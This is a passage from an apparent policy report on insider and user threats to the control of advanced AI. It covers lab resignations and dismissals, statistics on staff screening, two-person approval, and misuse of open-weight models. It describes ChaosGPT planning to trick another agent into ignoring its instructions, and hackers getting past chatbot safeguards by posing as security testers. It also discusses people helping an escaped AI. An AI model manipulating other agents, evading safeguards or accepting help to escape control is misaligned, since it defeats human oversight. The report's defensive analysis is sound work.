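Aum also used insiders at other organisations. According to a 1995 report by US Senate investigators, a cult member who worked as a researcher at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries helped other members get into the company's research centre in Hiroshima to copy data. His employer would have seen a qualified researcher with a steady job. This is the best historical example of what people fear at AI laboratories, that someone with legitimate access serves a group that wants the world to end. Such cases are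 rare, and this one depended on a disciplined organisation that told its members what to do.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, the best-known AI company insider of 2026, resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September and didn't damage anything. He had worked on training new models there, and had also worked at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He accused both of racing towards AI systems that improve themselves, and urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

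The researcher who quit Anthropic called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that Anthropic's efforts were earnest, but that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

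Anthropic did not immediately respond to the resignation. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. In a CBS News interview that month, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called the pace of progress a warning sign and a reason to slow down. The company still kept building AI, on the theory that its rivals would be less careful.

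Other people doubt the warnings themselves. Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the dangers to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon doesn't fit that theory well, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too. Security specialists have a better objection. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, like Kapoor and Narayanan, sees the recent incidents mainly as security failures, according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

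Coxon may be wrong about how dangerous AI is, but that has no bearing on his motive. He wants people to keep control of AI and is asking governments to help, which someone who wanted governments to fall would be unlikely to do. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he was due to testify to New York City Council in October at the request of its Speaker. His views on the existing order and on uncontrolled AI, the two questions from the earlier section, are the opposite of those of someone who wants everything destroyed.

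His alarm isn't unusual either. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow AI development deliberately, according to Nolan. Anthropic's chief executive also signed it, To Vima notes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and he has kept his job. An employer that treated alarm as a warning sign would have to investigate hundreds of its own staff.

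### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The other dispute is harder to judge because the company says its employees broke rules. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The initial allegation was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

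Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo that agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". But it hasn't disclosed the specific violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'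 firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story about a new kind of model that is harder to monitor, and say that the article undermined their own work. Each also answers a separate accusation:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. In his view, talking to METR was his job.
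- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. He says that senior people supported this, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she had asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

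Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies on the investigation "in real time", so someone could have broken a rule in good faith, or followed an old norm just as the company abandoned it. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little about former employees, and the three researchers have reputations to defend. Written reasons, the policies in force at the time and the messages themselves could resolve much of the dispute, but the public has seen none of OpenAI's evidence.

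Neither account describes sabotage. OpenAI hasn't accused the three of weakening a safeguard or helping a model escape, and they were asking the company to keep its models easier to monitor. Even if every allegation about confidential information is true, the three would have breached the company's trust, but that wouldn't be evidence either way about whether they had a destructive motive.

The critical path model also raises a concern about the employer. Shaw and Sellers warn that abrupt dismissal can make a resentful employee more dangerous, and Korbak says that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. But companies have reason to cut off access at once, because many attackers in the American sabotage cases had already left. A company can end access immediately and still explain its reasons properly. Wang's account, if accurate, points to a more basic failure, in which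 an employee kept access that she didn't need and had asked to lose. That would have been a risk with anyone in her place.

### Dissent, leaks and sabotage

Dissent is open disagreement, as when Coxon resigned or Hubinger agreed with him. A whistleblower goes further by disclosing evidence of danger or wrongdoing to someone who might act on it, sometimes against the employer's wishes. A saboteur damages the company's systems or safeguards, and usually has to hide it. An employee who reports a broken monitor and one who secretly breaks it may both be angry with the company, but the report makes the AI easier to control.

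Some acts are hard to classify, such as publishing a model's weights and calling it whistleblowing. In these cases, it helps to ask whether the employee disclosed more than the recipient needed to understand the problem. Sending a regulator a summary of a failed test is well within that limit, but posting a full copy of the model online exceeds it, because showing that a model is dangerous hardly ever requires releasing it.

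Companies have a reasonable case for strict rules. Details an employee shares with a trusted outside researcher may spread further, and a foreign spy could pretend to be a worried safety researcher. OpenAI says it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust". But employees who have to guess which conversations are allowed will also avoid useful ones.

The main danger in treating alarm as disloyalty is that it discourages employees from reporting problems openly. When they see a critic under suspicion, some will stop reporting problems and others will leak anonymously, because complaining openly has become riskier. The company then hears about failures later. This barely affects a saboteur, who had no reason to complain, and he becomes harder to spot if colleagues no longer want to report anything. The most safety-minded employees may also leave, which could make the remaining staff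 less likely to notice an escaping model.

OpenAI's leaders had already missed the significance of message-board activity that one of their teams noticed before the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak and colleagues say that their firing has made former coworkers afraid to speak. Those who were fired aren't neutral witnesses, and nobody seems to have measured the effect, but if they are right, employees may not report the next such observation.

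AI employees have asked for whistle-blower protections since at least June 2024, when current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also wrote that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

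California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has met part of that request since January 2026. It protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so employees who work with them need written rules from their employer about what they may share. Korbak and colleagues ask for such rules.

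### How to judge a case

An assessor who receives a worrying report about an employee can work through four questions in order. The employee's access comes first because it limits the harm they could do, and conduct comes before motive because it is easier to establish.

1. **What could this person do alone?** If she could copy weights or switch off monitoring without anyone else's approval, the company should require a second person for everyone in that role. It can do this immediately and without deciding whether she is guilty of anything.
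2. **What has she done?** The assessor should look at records and separate opinions from broken rules, and broken rules from damage. Did she tell someone who could fix the problem, or did she hide what she was doing? If she concealed a change to a safeguard, her access should stop while the company investigates, whatever her reasons.
3. **Why did she do it?** Money, revenge, pressure from someone else and misplaced enthusiasm all deserve attention before ideology, because the known cases suggest that they are more common. If ideology still seems likely, the assessor can ask what she wants to happen to society and what she expects the AI to do. Fear of losing control of AI counts against a destructive motive.
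4. **How has the employer behaved?** The company may have ignored an earlier warning, written an unclear rule or left her with access she didn't need. Someone outside her chain of command should check this, and should also ask whether the planned response would make things worse. She should get the reasons in writing and a chance to answer them.

Suppose an engineer with powerful access has told colleagues that the company is reckless and the government useless, and has sent her managers three reports about gaps in the monitoring. Everything she has done has made the model easier to control, so the company should fix the gaps and thank her. If the logs instead show that she switched off the monitoring and deleted the record, the company should suspend her access immediately, even if she has never mentioned politics.

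## Screening staff

An employer who screens staff looks at people who have done nothing suspicious and tries to pick out the few who might one day do harm. This is much harder than the assessor's task in the last section, which was to investigate a worrying report, mostly because there are so few such people.

### Whom to screen

Most people at an AI company couldn't do much to free a model. A recruiter or a lawyer usually can't copy weights or switch off monitoring, so checking them closely costs money and privacy for little gain in safety. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends scaling the checks to the harm that each person's access would allow:

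- Most staff need only a check of their immigration status and of official watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test whether the models could help with weapons or hacking, warrant a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards warrant the closest scrutiny.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a similar rule. AI companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably get it. This rule might not have prevented the Mistral leak, which the company blamed on a customer's employee.

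When a threat is rare, nearly everyone a test flags is flagged by mistake. Screening a smaller group reduces the number of these mistakes, though it doesn't make the test more accurate.

### Looking for five people in 5,000

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom would sabotage a safeguard if they got the chance. A test catches 80% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. These figures are all assumptions, and they favor the test.

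| | Would sabotage | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 500 | 504 |
| Cleared | 1 | 4,495 | 4,496 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

The test's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are saboteurs, is 4 out of 504, or 0.8%. A flag raises the chance that someone is a saboteur from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 125. But if the company dismissed everyone with a flag, it would lose a tenth of its staff to remove four saboteurs, and one of the five saboteurs would still be at work.

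The assumption of five saboteurs may also be far too high. The calculation in the first section gave an expected 0.05 attempts for a company of this size. At that rate, only about one flag in 12,500 would correctly identify a saboteur.

A second, equally accurate test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the company gave it to the 504 flagged people, it would flag about 3 of the 4 saboteurs and 50 of the 500 innocent people. The positive predictive value would rise to about 6%, but the company would find only about 3 of the original 5 saboteurs.

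Independence is a strong assumption, because someone who can lie to one interviewer can probably lie to the next, and an innocent person's odd sense of humour may alarm both. If half of the innocent people with a first flag also got a second, 250 innocent people would be flagged twice, and only about 1.3% of everyone flagged twice would be saboteurs. For half its flags to be correct, a test that catches 80% of saboteurs could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 1,250.

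The US National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), worked through the same problem for government laboratories. It imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, the same proportion as the saboteurs in the example above. It also assumed a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. Examiners can set the polygraph to catch more spies or to accuse fewer loyal people.

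| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Share of fails who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The Council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. "Did you take this file yesterday?" is a much clearer question than "Have you ever revealed a secret?" Screening applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to predict future behaviour from past behaviour that may be quite different.

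The Council did think that polygraphs might deter some spies and prompt some confessions. But people who trust polygraphs too much may neglect other precautions.

### Attitude, personality or conduct

A company worried about destructive political motives might want to test for the motive itself. Suppose it has a perfect test and 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are saboteurs. Suppose also that 5% of the staff hold the motive, and that holding it makes a person ten times as likely to commit sabotage. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured the multiplier.

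If *r* is the risk for someone without the motive, then 4,750 × *r* + 250 × 10*r* = 5, so *r* is about 0.07%. The risk for someone with the motive is about 0.7%.

| | People | Saboteurs | Share who never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the motive | 250 | 1.7 | 99.3% |
| Don't hold it | 4,750 | 3.3 | 99.9% |

Over 99% of people with the motive never act on it, and about two thirds of saboteurs don't have it. If a test measured the motive perfectly, the share of flagged people who were saboteurs would therefore be as low as with the imperfect test above, and the test would miss more saboteurs. For half of the saboteurs to come from the group with the motive, the multiplier would have to be 19.

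The survey evidence suggests counting Rebuilders as well, which would raise the share with the motive to about 15%. With the same tenfold multiplier, nearly two thirds of the saboteurs would have the motive. But so would 750 people in total, and more than 99.5% of them would never act.

Screening for personality has the same weakness as screening for attitudes, because most callous or resentful people never sabotage anything. Conduct is more directly connected to the harm. An employee who copies model weights to a private laptop may have a good explanation, and the company can check it against her assignments and the access logs. But if she says she would like to see society burn, no record can show whether she will act on it.

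### How well the tools work

**Background checks** are best at establishing facts, such as whether applicants are who they say they are. North Korean operatives have got American IT jobs with stolen identities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial checks usually cover only criminal records and past jobs. Investigators for a US security clearance also examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. These broader checks help against foreign recruitment and blackmail.

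But a check at hiring misses intentions that form later, as they did in most of the British cases. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden both held security clearances when they took the secrets they leaked.

**Interviews** are a poor way to detect lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 judges in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. With the same accuracy, an interviewer who questioned all 5,000 staff would catch about 2 of the 5 saboteurs and wrongly suspect about 1,950 other people. Each suspect would have a 0.12% chance of being a saboteur, compared with 0.10% for a staff member chosen at random. Most of the judges in these experiments could rely only on what they saw and heard. An interviewer who can compare the answers with records should do better, so interviews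 are more useful for checking facts than for judging sincerity.

**Integrity tests** are questionnaires about honesty, rule-breaking and related traits. In a research review, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that scores had a corrected correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that employees admitted themselves, but only 0.15 with misconduct in company records or reports from other people. The lower correlation accounts for about 2% of the variation in misconduct. Such studies mostly cover ordinary misconduct, such as theft or absence, so even this figure may not apply to sabotage.

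The EU Code requires "periodic personnel integrity testing", which may not be the same as screening. The phrase appears alongside simulated attacks in a list of ways to check that security works, so it could well mean staged tests of whether staff follow the rules.

**Personality scales** are easy to fake. Scott Birkeland and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) that job applicants scored almost half a standard deviation higher on both conscientiousness and emotional stability than people who had nothing at stake. The Need for Chaos scale would be even easier to fake, because every applicant knows that employers don't want someone who would burn society to the ground. Researchers designed it for surveys in which people lose nothing by being honest. In a job interview, it would mainly identify people who answer honestly,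 and a careful saboteur would pass.

**Personnel reliability programmes**, used in the nuclear industry, combine several of these tools and continue after hiring. Under US rules (10 CFR 73.56), a nuclear plant may give someone unescorted access only after checking their identity, job history, credit and criminal record and arranging a psychological assessment. Colleagues must then report worrying behaviour, and a separate rule requires random drug and alcohol tests. These programmes can remove someone who is drunk or unwell before an accident happens. It is hard to tell how many saboteurs they stop, because sabotage at nuclear plants is rare.

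Biologists have debated whether to copy this model. After the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins for the anthrax letters, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered a national programme for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The board advised against one in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) because there was too little evidence that such programmes stop malicious insiders to justify the burden on research. This advice probably also applies to AI laboratories, which resemble biology laboratories more than power stations because their staff move between projects and depend on open discussion.

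### How often to check

The US government used to review people with security clearances only once every several years. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* describes how leaks by Manning, Snowden and others helped persuade the government to adopt continuous vetting, under a reform that began in 2018. Gekker and colleagues recommend that AI companies repeat their checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly.

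Repeating a psychological test, by contrast, causes false alarms to accumulate. If a test wrongly flags 10% of innocent people each year, and its mistakes are independent from year to year, 41% of innocent staff will have been flagged at least once after five years. Rechecking a court register doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because whether someone was arrested is a matter of fact. The EU Code also requires companies to review, at least every six months, who is authorised to access unreleased weights. That review may well prevent more harm than a yearly questionnaire, without insulting staff.

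### After a flag

The National Research Council advised agencies that use polygraphs to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors use imperfect screening tests in a similar way, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with. The Council found no such test to follow a failed polygraph, and an AI company has none for destructive motives.

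The company can respond to a flag by looking at the person's conduct, as it would after any worrying report, and closing the case by a fixed date if it finds nothing. If each case took 20 hours, the 504 flags in the first example would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly six people's work for a year. If the company instead tested only the 200 people who could do serious damage, it would wrongly flag about 20 of them. Each flag would still almost certainly be wrong, but a small team could investigate 20 cases properly.

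The employee should still get the reasons and a chance to answer, unless telling her would ruin an investigation into something she has actually done. US nuclear plants must offer a review to people they deny access.

### What the law allows

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the US from using lie detectors to screen staff or applicants, with some exceptions. Other laws limit what employers can ask about health and politics.

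**Health.** Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (42 U.S.C. § 12112(d)), an employer may not require a medical examination before offering someone a job. After an offer, it may require one if everyone starting the same kind of job has to take it. For existing staff, the examination must be "job-related and consistent with business necessity". A psychological test counts as medical if it is designed to reveal a mental disorder. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Act by using a clinical personality test to decide on promotions. A questionnaire about honesty usually doesn't count as medical, and the Need for Chaos scale probably wouldn't either, but a clinical measure of psychopathy might.

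**Politics in California.** California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters, forbids employers to control or direct employees' political activities or affiliations, or to influence them by threatening dismissal (Labor Code sections 1101 and 1102). Courts have interpreted "political activity" to include supporting a cause in public, but it is less clear whether a private answer on a questionnaire counts. Even so, a company that refused to promote anyone who wanted to abolish the existing government would risk a lawsuit. The law doesn't protect politically motivated sabotage.

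California also requires a company that pays an outside firm for an investigative report on an applicant to tell her in writing what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her ask for a copy. Just Security quotes Tom Lyons, who works against economic espionage, as telling the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with a candidate. His objection makes sense for spies, but an innocent applicant may need the copy to discover that the firm has confused her with someone else. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the check and give companies only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources, but it would leave the applicant with even less information to contest.

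Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the processing of data that reveal political opinions or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. A score that measures a person's desire to tear down political institutions would very likely fall under this rule. Explicit consent is one exception, but European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when refusing might cost them their jobs. Article 10 restricts the use of criminal records, so even the background checks in the EU Code need a basis in law.

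**Predicting crime with AI.** Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. A company that used a model to identify future saboteurs from their messages would be doing something close to this. The European Commission's guidelines treat the ban as aimed mainly at police and those acting for them, so it may not cover an employer protecting its own systems. The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Article 5 separately bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

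In both places, then, an employer is on firmer ground with an access log than with a theory about someone's character.

### Who pays for the mistakes

Some groups are more prone to false alarms than others. The National Research Council reported evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph much as liars do. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Alliyza Lim and colleagues found that people who watched filmed interviews judged autistic adults more deceptive than others. Black Americans score slightly higher than white Americans on the Need for Chaos scale, so a cut-off score would probably flag more of them, even though there is no evidence that they are more likely to commit sabotage. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act lets employees challenge a test with such an effect unless the employer can show that the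 job requires it.

Questions about foreign ties are hard on immigrants. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct, not by their nationality alone. That is fairer, but a loyal employee whose parents live in China will still have more Chinese contacts than a colleague from Ohio.

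Screening could also create some of the danger it is meant to prevent. An employee who loses a project because of a secret score may well feel that she is losing her deserved place, and people who feel this way tend to score higher on Need for Chaos. She may also want revenge, as most of the computer saboteurs in the American study did. Nobody has measured this effect, and a discreet check that leads nowhere may do no harm. But if just four of the 500 innocent people in the first example became saboteurs because of how the company treated them, the test would have created as many saboteurs as it found.

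### Protections that work whatever the motive

A company can avoid most of these problems by making it hard for anyone to do serious damage alone. Under two-person approval, an engineer can't switch off the monitoring on a powerful model unless a colleague agrees. If the system picks that colleague at random and 5 of the 5,000 staff are saboteurs, a saboteur's chance of getting another saboteur is less than 0.1%.

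The bigger weakness of two-person approval is carelessness. If colleagues approve 10% of requests without reading them, a saboteur has a 10% chance of getting a harmful change approved on her first try. She can try again, but each time she risks a colleague reading the change and reporting her. Two-person approval is much weaker against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose members could approve one another's requests if they chose their own partners, or against a chief executive who can order both people to agree.

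Giving each person only the access they need makes many screening decisions unnecessary. If an engineer doesn't need the raw weights, she doesn't get access to them, and nobody has to judge whether she would leak them. The drawback is that people sometimes need a file they can't open, and if they have to wait days for it, they will look for ways around the system.

Fair treatment seems to reduce ordinary employee theft. Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) compared three factories owned by one company, which cut wages by 15% for ten weeks at two of them. Theft rose at both, but it rose less where managers had explained the cut fully and with regret. Theft is very different from freeing an AI, but the result suggests that an employer can prevent some harm by how it delivers bad news. A grievance channel outside their own chain of command lets employees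 raise complaints before they become grudges.

People in a crisis need to be able to ask for help without losing their livelihood. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the airline Germanwings, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing himself and the 149 other people on board. French investigators found that he had hidden a severe mental illness from his employer, probably in part because he feared losing the right to fly. They recommended peer support for pilots and ways to reduce the financial harm of losing a licence. Many airlines began to require two people in the cockpit at all times.

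An AI company could treat a temporary loss of access like sick leave, with the same pay and a clear process for regaining access, because the people who most need help will keep quiet if asking for it ends their careers.

### What AI companies and their advisers propose

AI companies have tightened their staff checks since 2025, mainly out of concern about spies. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI had introduced "enhanced vetting of staff". OpenAI has also described dedicated insider-risk programmes, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* shows that it has a team to manage government clearances, though these are for employees on classified work.

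In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, including two-person approval, for its most capable models. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company promised better protection against "more sophisticated insider threats". Practice varies across the industry, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments.

In June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), told defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which might include "assisting with personnel vetting". Gekker and colleagues want to go further and adapt government background checks for staff with sensitive access, though they warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and put off talented people. The experts they consulted ranked the proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness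 among measures to improve AI security, and didn't put it in their top ten for importance. Some of the paper's contributors work for a firm that sells security services to AI companies, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

RAND, an American research organisation, has produced the most detailed plans. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states, and recommended reducing the number of people with access to weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the scheme to the research ideas behind the models. These are the staff measures that they add at each level:

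| Level | Meant to stop | Added staff measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opportunistic professional hackers | Security training, protection for whistleblowers, proper exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Screening of new hires, spot checks, automated monitoring of behaviour |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Two-person access, compulsory holidays and job rotation, reporting of relationships, travel rules |
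| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Staff with security clearance or equivalent, no remote work, housing on site |

Compulsory holidays can help expose insiders because a hidden scheme often comes to light when the person running it is away. The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a primary risk, but disagreed about whether the stricter measures justified the burden on research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the use of cleared staff an imperfect defence against a planted agent, even at level 5.

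The scheme puts whistleblower protection one level below the screening of new hires, so a company following it would have that protection first. That order makes sense for a company worried about losing control of a model, since colleagues may be best placed to notice something odd. Two-person access comes only at level 4, a late placement that makes sense for research ideas, which dozens of people must discuss every day. But few people ever need to switch off a powerful model's monitoring, so requiring two people for that would disrupt work much less and should come before any test of personality or politics.

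## Judging and limiting misuse by users

An engineer's employer runs the system, so it can require two-person approval to stop her from freeing a model alone. A user at home needs no one else's approval. If he reaches the model over the internet, the company that hosts it can monitor his requests and close his account. If he has downloaded the weights, other people may not even know that he is using the model.

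A user could support uncontrolled AI in three ways. The simplest is to give an agent a destructive goal, such as shutting down a hospital's computers. A user who does this is treating the agent as a weapon and would normally want it to obey, but could lose control of it by letting it run unsupervised.

A user could also run a model without safeguards. An assessor can infer very little from this alone, because novelists, security testers and people tired of refusals all have reasons to want such a model.

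Finally, he could supply an escaped AI with computers, money or accounts. It would need somewhere to run and a way to pay for it, and many services require a phone number or an identity document, which a human can provide. This is the clearest sign of support for uncontrolled AI, though he may be acting out of affection for a chatbot or because the AI pays him. There seems to be no public case of anyone knowingly doing this.

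*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting runaway agents from public information, notes that investigators usually trace human attackers through their relationships and messages, which an AI agent doesn't have. A person who helps an agent does have them, as well as a server bill in his name. His help might keep the agent running for longer, but investigators could trace him.

### From ChaosGPT to the agents of 2026

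In April 2023 someone told an AI agent to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". The agent, ChaosGPT, was a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model break a goal into tasks and work through them using tools such as web search. The user set it to "continuous" mode, so it would carry on until it had finished.

ChaosGPT didn't get far. According to VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), it searched Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb from 1961. It set up a second AI agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was only interested in peace. ChaosGPT planned to trick the second agent into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to Google. It also posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

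The user's motive is unclear, but he or she published a video of the experiment, so it was probably a joke or a demonstration. The agent wasn't out of control. It relied on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, so OpenAI could have cut it off.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* described the episode as an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people could each cause a disaster alone, so only one of them has to act for it to happen. But the model in 2023 was far too weak to cause a disaster.

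Agents have become much more capable since then. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) reports that a small group of hackers stole hundreds of millions of Mexican government records with help from Claude and ChatGPT. The hackers were relatively unskilled, and got past the models' safeguards by posing as security testers. Agents have also broken into computers without a human attacker, as at Hugging Face. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that agents built by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic got into hundreds of company and government systems in the US and Australia in 2026. If someone gave a current agent ChaosGPT's instructions and got it to accept them, it could do serious damage, although it almost certainly still couldn't destroy humanity.

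### What open weights change

OpenAI could have closed the ChaosGPT user's account, but people who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't need an account. No one else keeps a record of their requests or can take back their copies of the model.

They can also remove the safeguards. A developer teaches a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism reports that this is often cheap, and that people share the altered models on the same public sites as the originals. Removing the safeguards can make a model less capable, and it gets harder as models get larger. But the two altered models the organisation tested complied with 89% and 100% of its requests for help with terrorism.

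Refusal rates for an open-weight model describe only the version its maker released, because users can lower them by altering the weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) introduced Beam, an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. But it complies with only 81.5% of harmless requests, which may give some ordinary users a reason to look for an altered version.

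Open release still has large benefits. Organisations can save money, keep sensitive data on their own premises and adapt a model to their needs. A country without a leading AI company can run a capable system under its own laws. Despite its alarm, Tech Against Terrorism thinks that the future of AI probably depends on open weights. Someone who dislikes AI companies may prefer open models because these models spread power more widely, so downloading one is not a sign of a destructive motive.

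As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. In July, British and American government testers measured the gap in hacking ability on a 32-step attack. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. The gap gives defenders some warning, because they can see what a closed model does before anyone can download something similar. But it doesn't make open-weight models safe, because once closed models reach a dangerous level, defenders have only those months to prepare for open-weight models that can do the same.

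Size is another barrier. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Even at four bits each, Beam's parameters take up about 250 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. The assumption in the first section's arithmetic that a capable open-weight model would give everyone access is therefore too pessimistic for now. However, someone with enough computers could run an altered model and sell access over the internet to customers who would need only an account.

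### What destructive people have used AI for

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four other people. He believed that nobody should have children, and he had posted material online explaining his views. US prosecutors later said he had asked an AI chat application about explosives.

No known case comes closer than this one to a person who wanted humanity to end and had access to AI. He used it to look things up. Nothing prosecutors have made public suggests that he wanted to free an AI or expected one to end humanity.

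Neves describes a similar attitude among extremists more generally. They use AI for translation, propaganda and planning, but are well behind cybercriminals. Knowledge passes between the two groups through people who belong to both and through tools that cybercriminals build and sell. Neves's team found a Telegram channel advertising an AI assistant that would search databases for "victims", along with agents that would control malicious software on a victim's computer. They also found "sovereign citizens", who deny that ordinary law applies to them, sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People who pay for such tools want them to follow their instructions.

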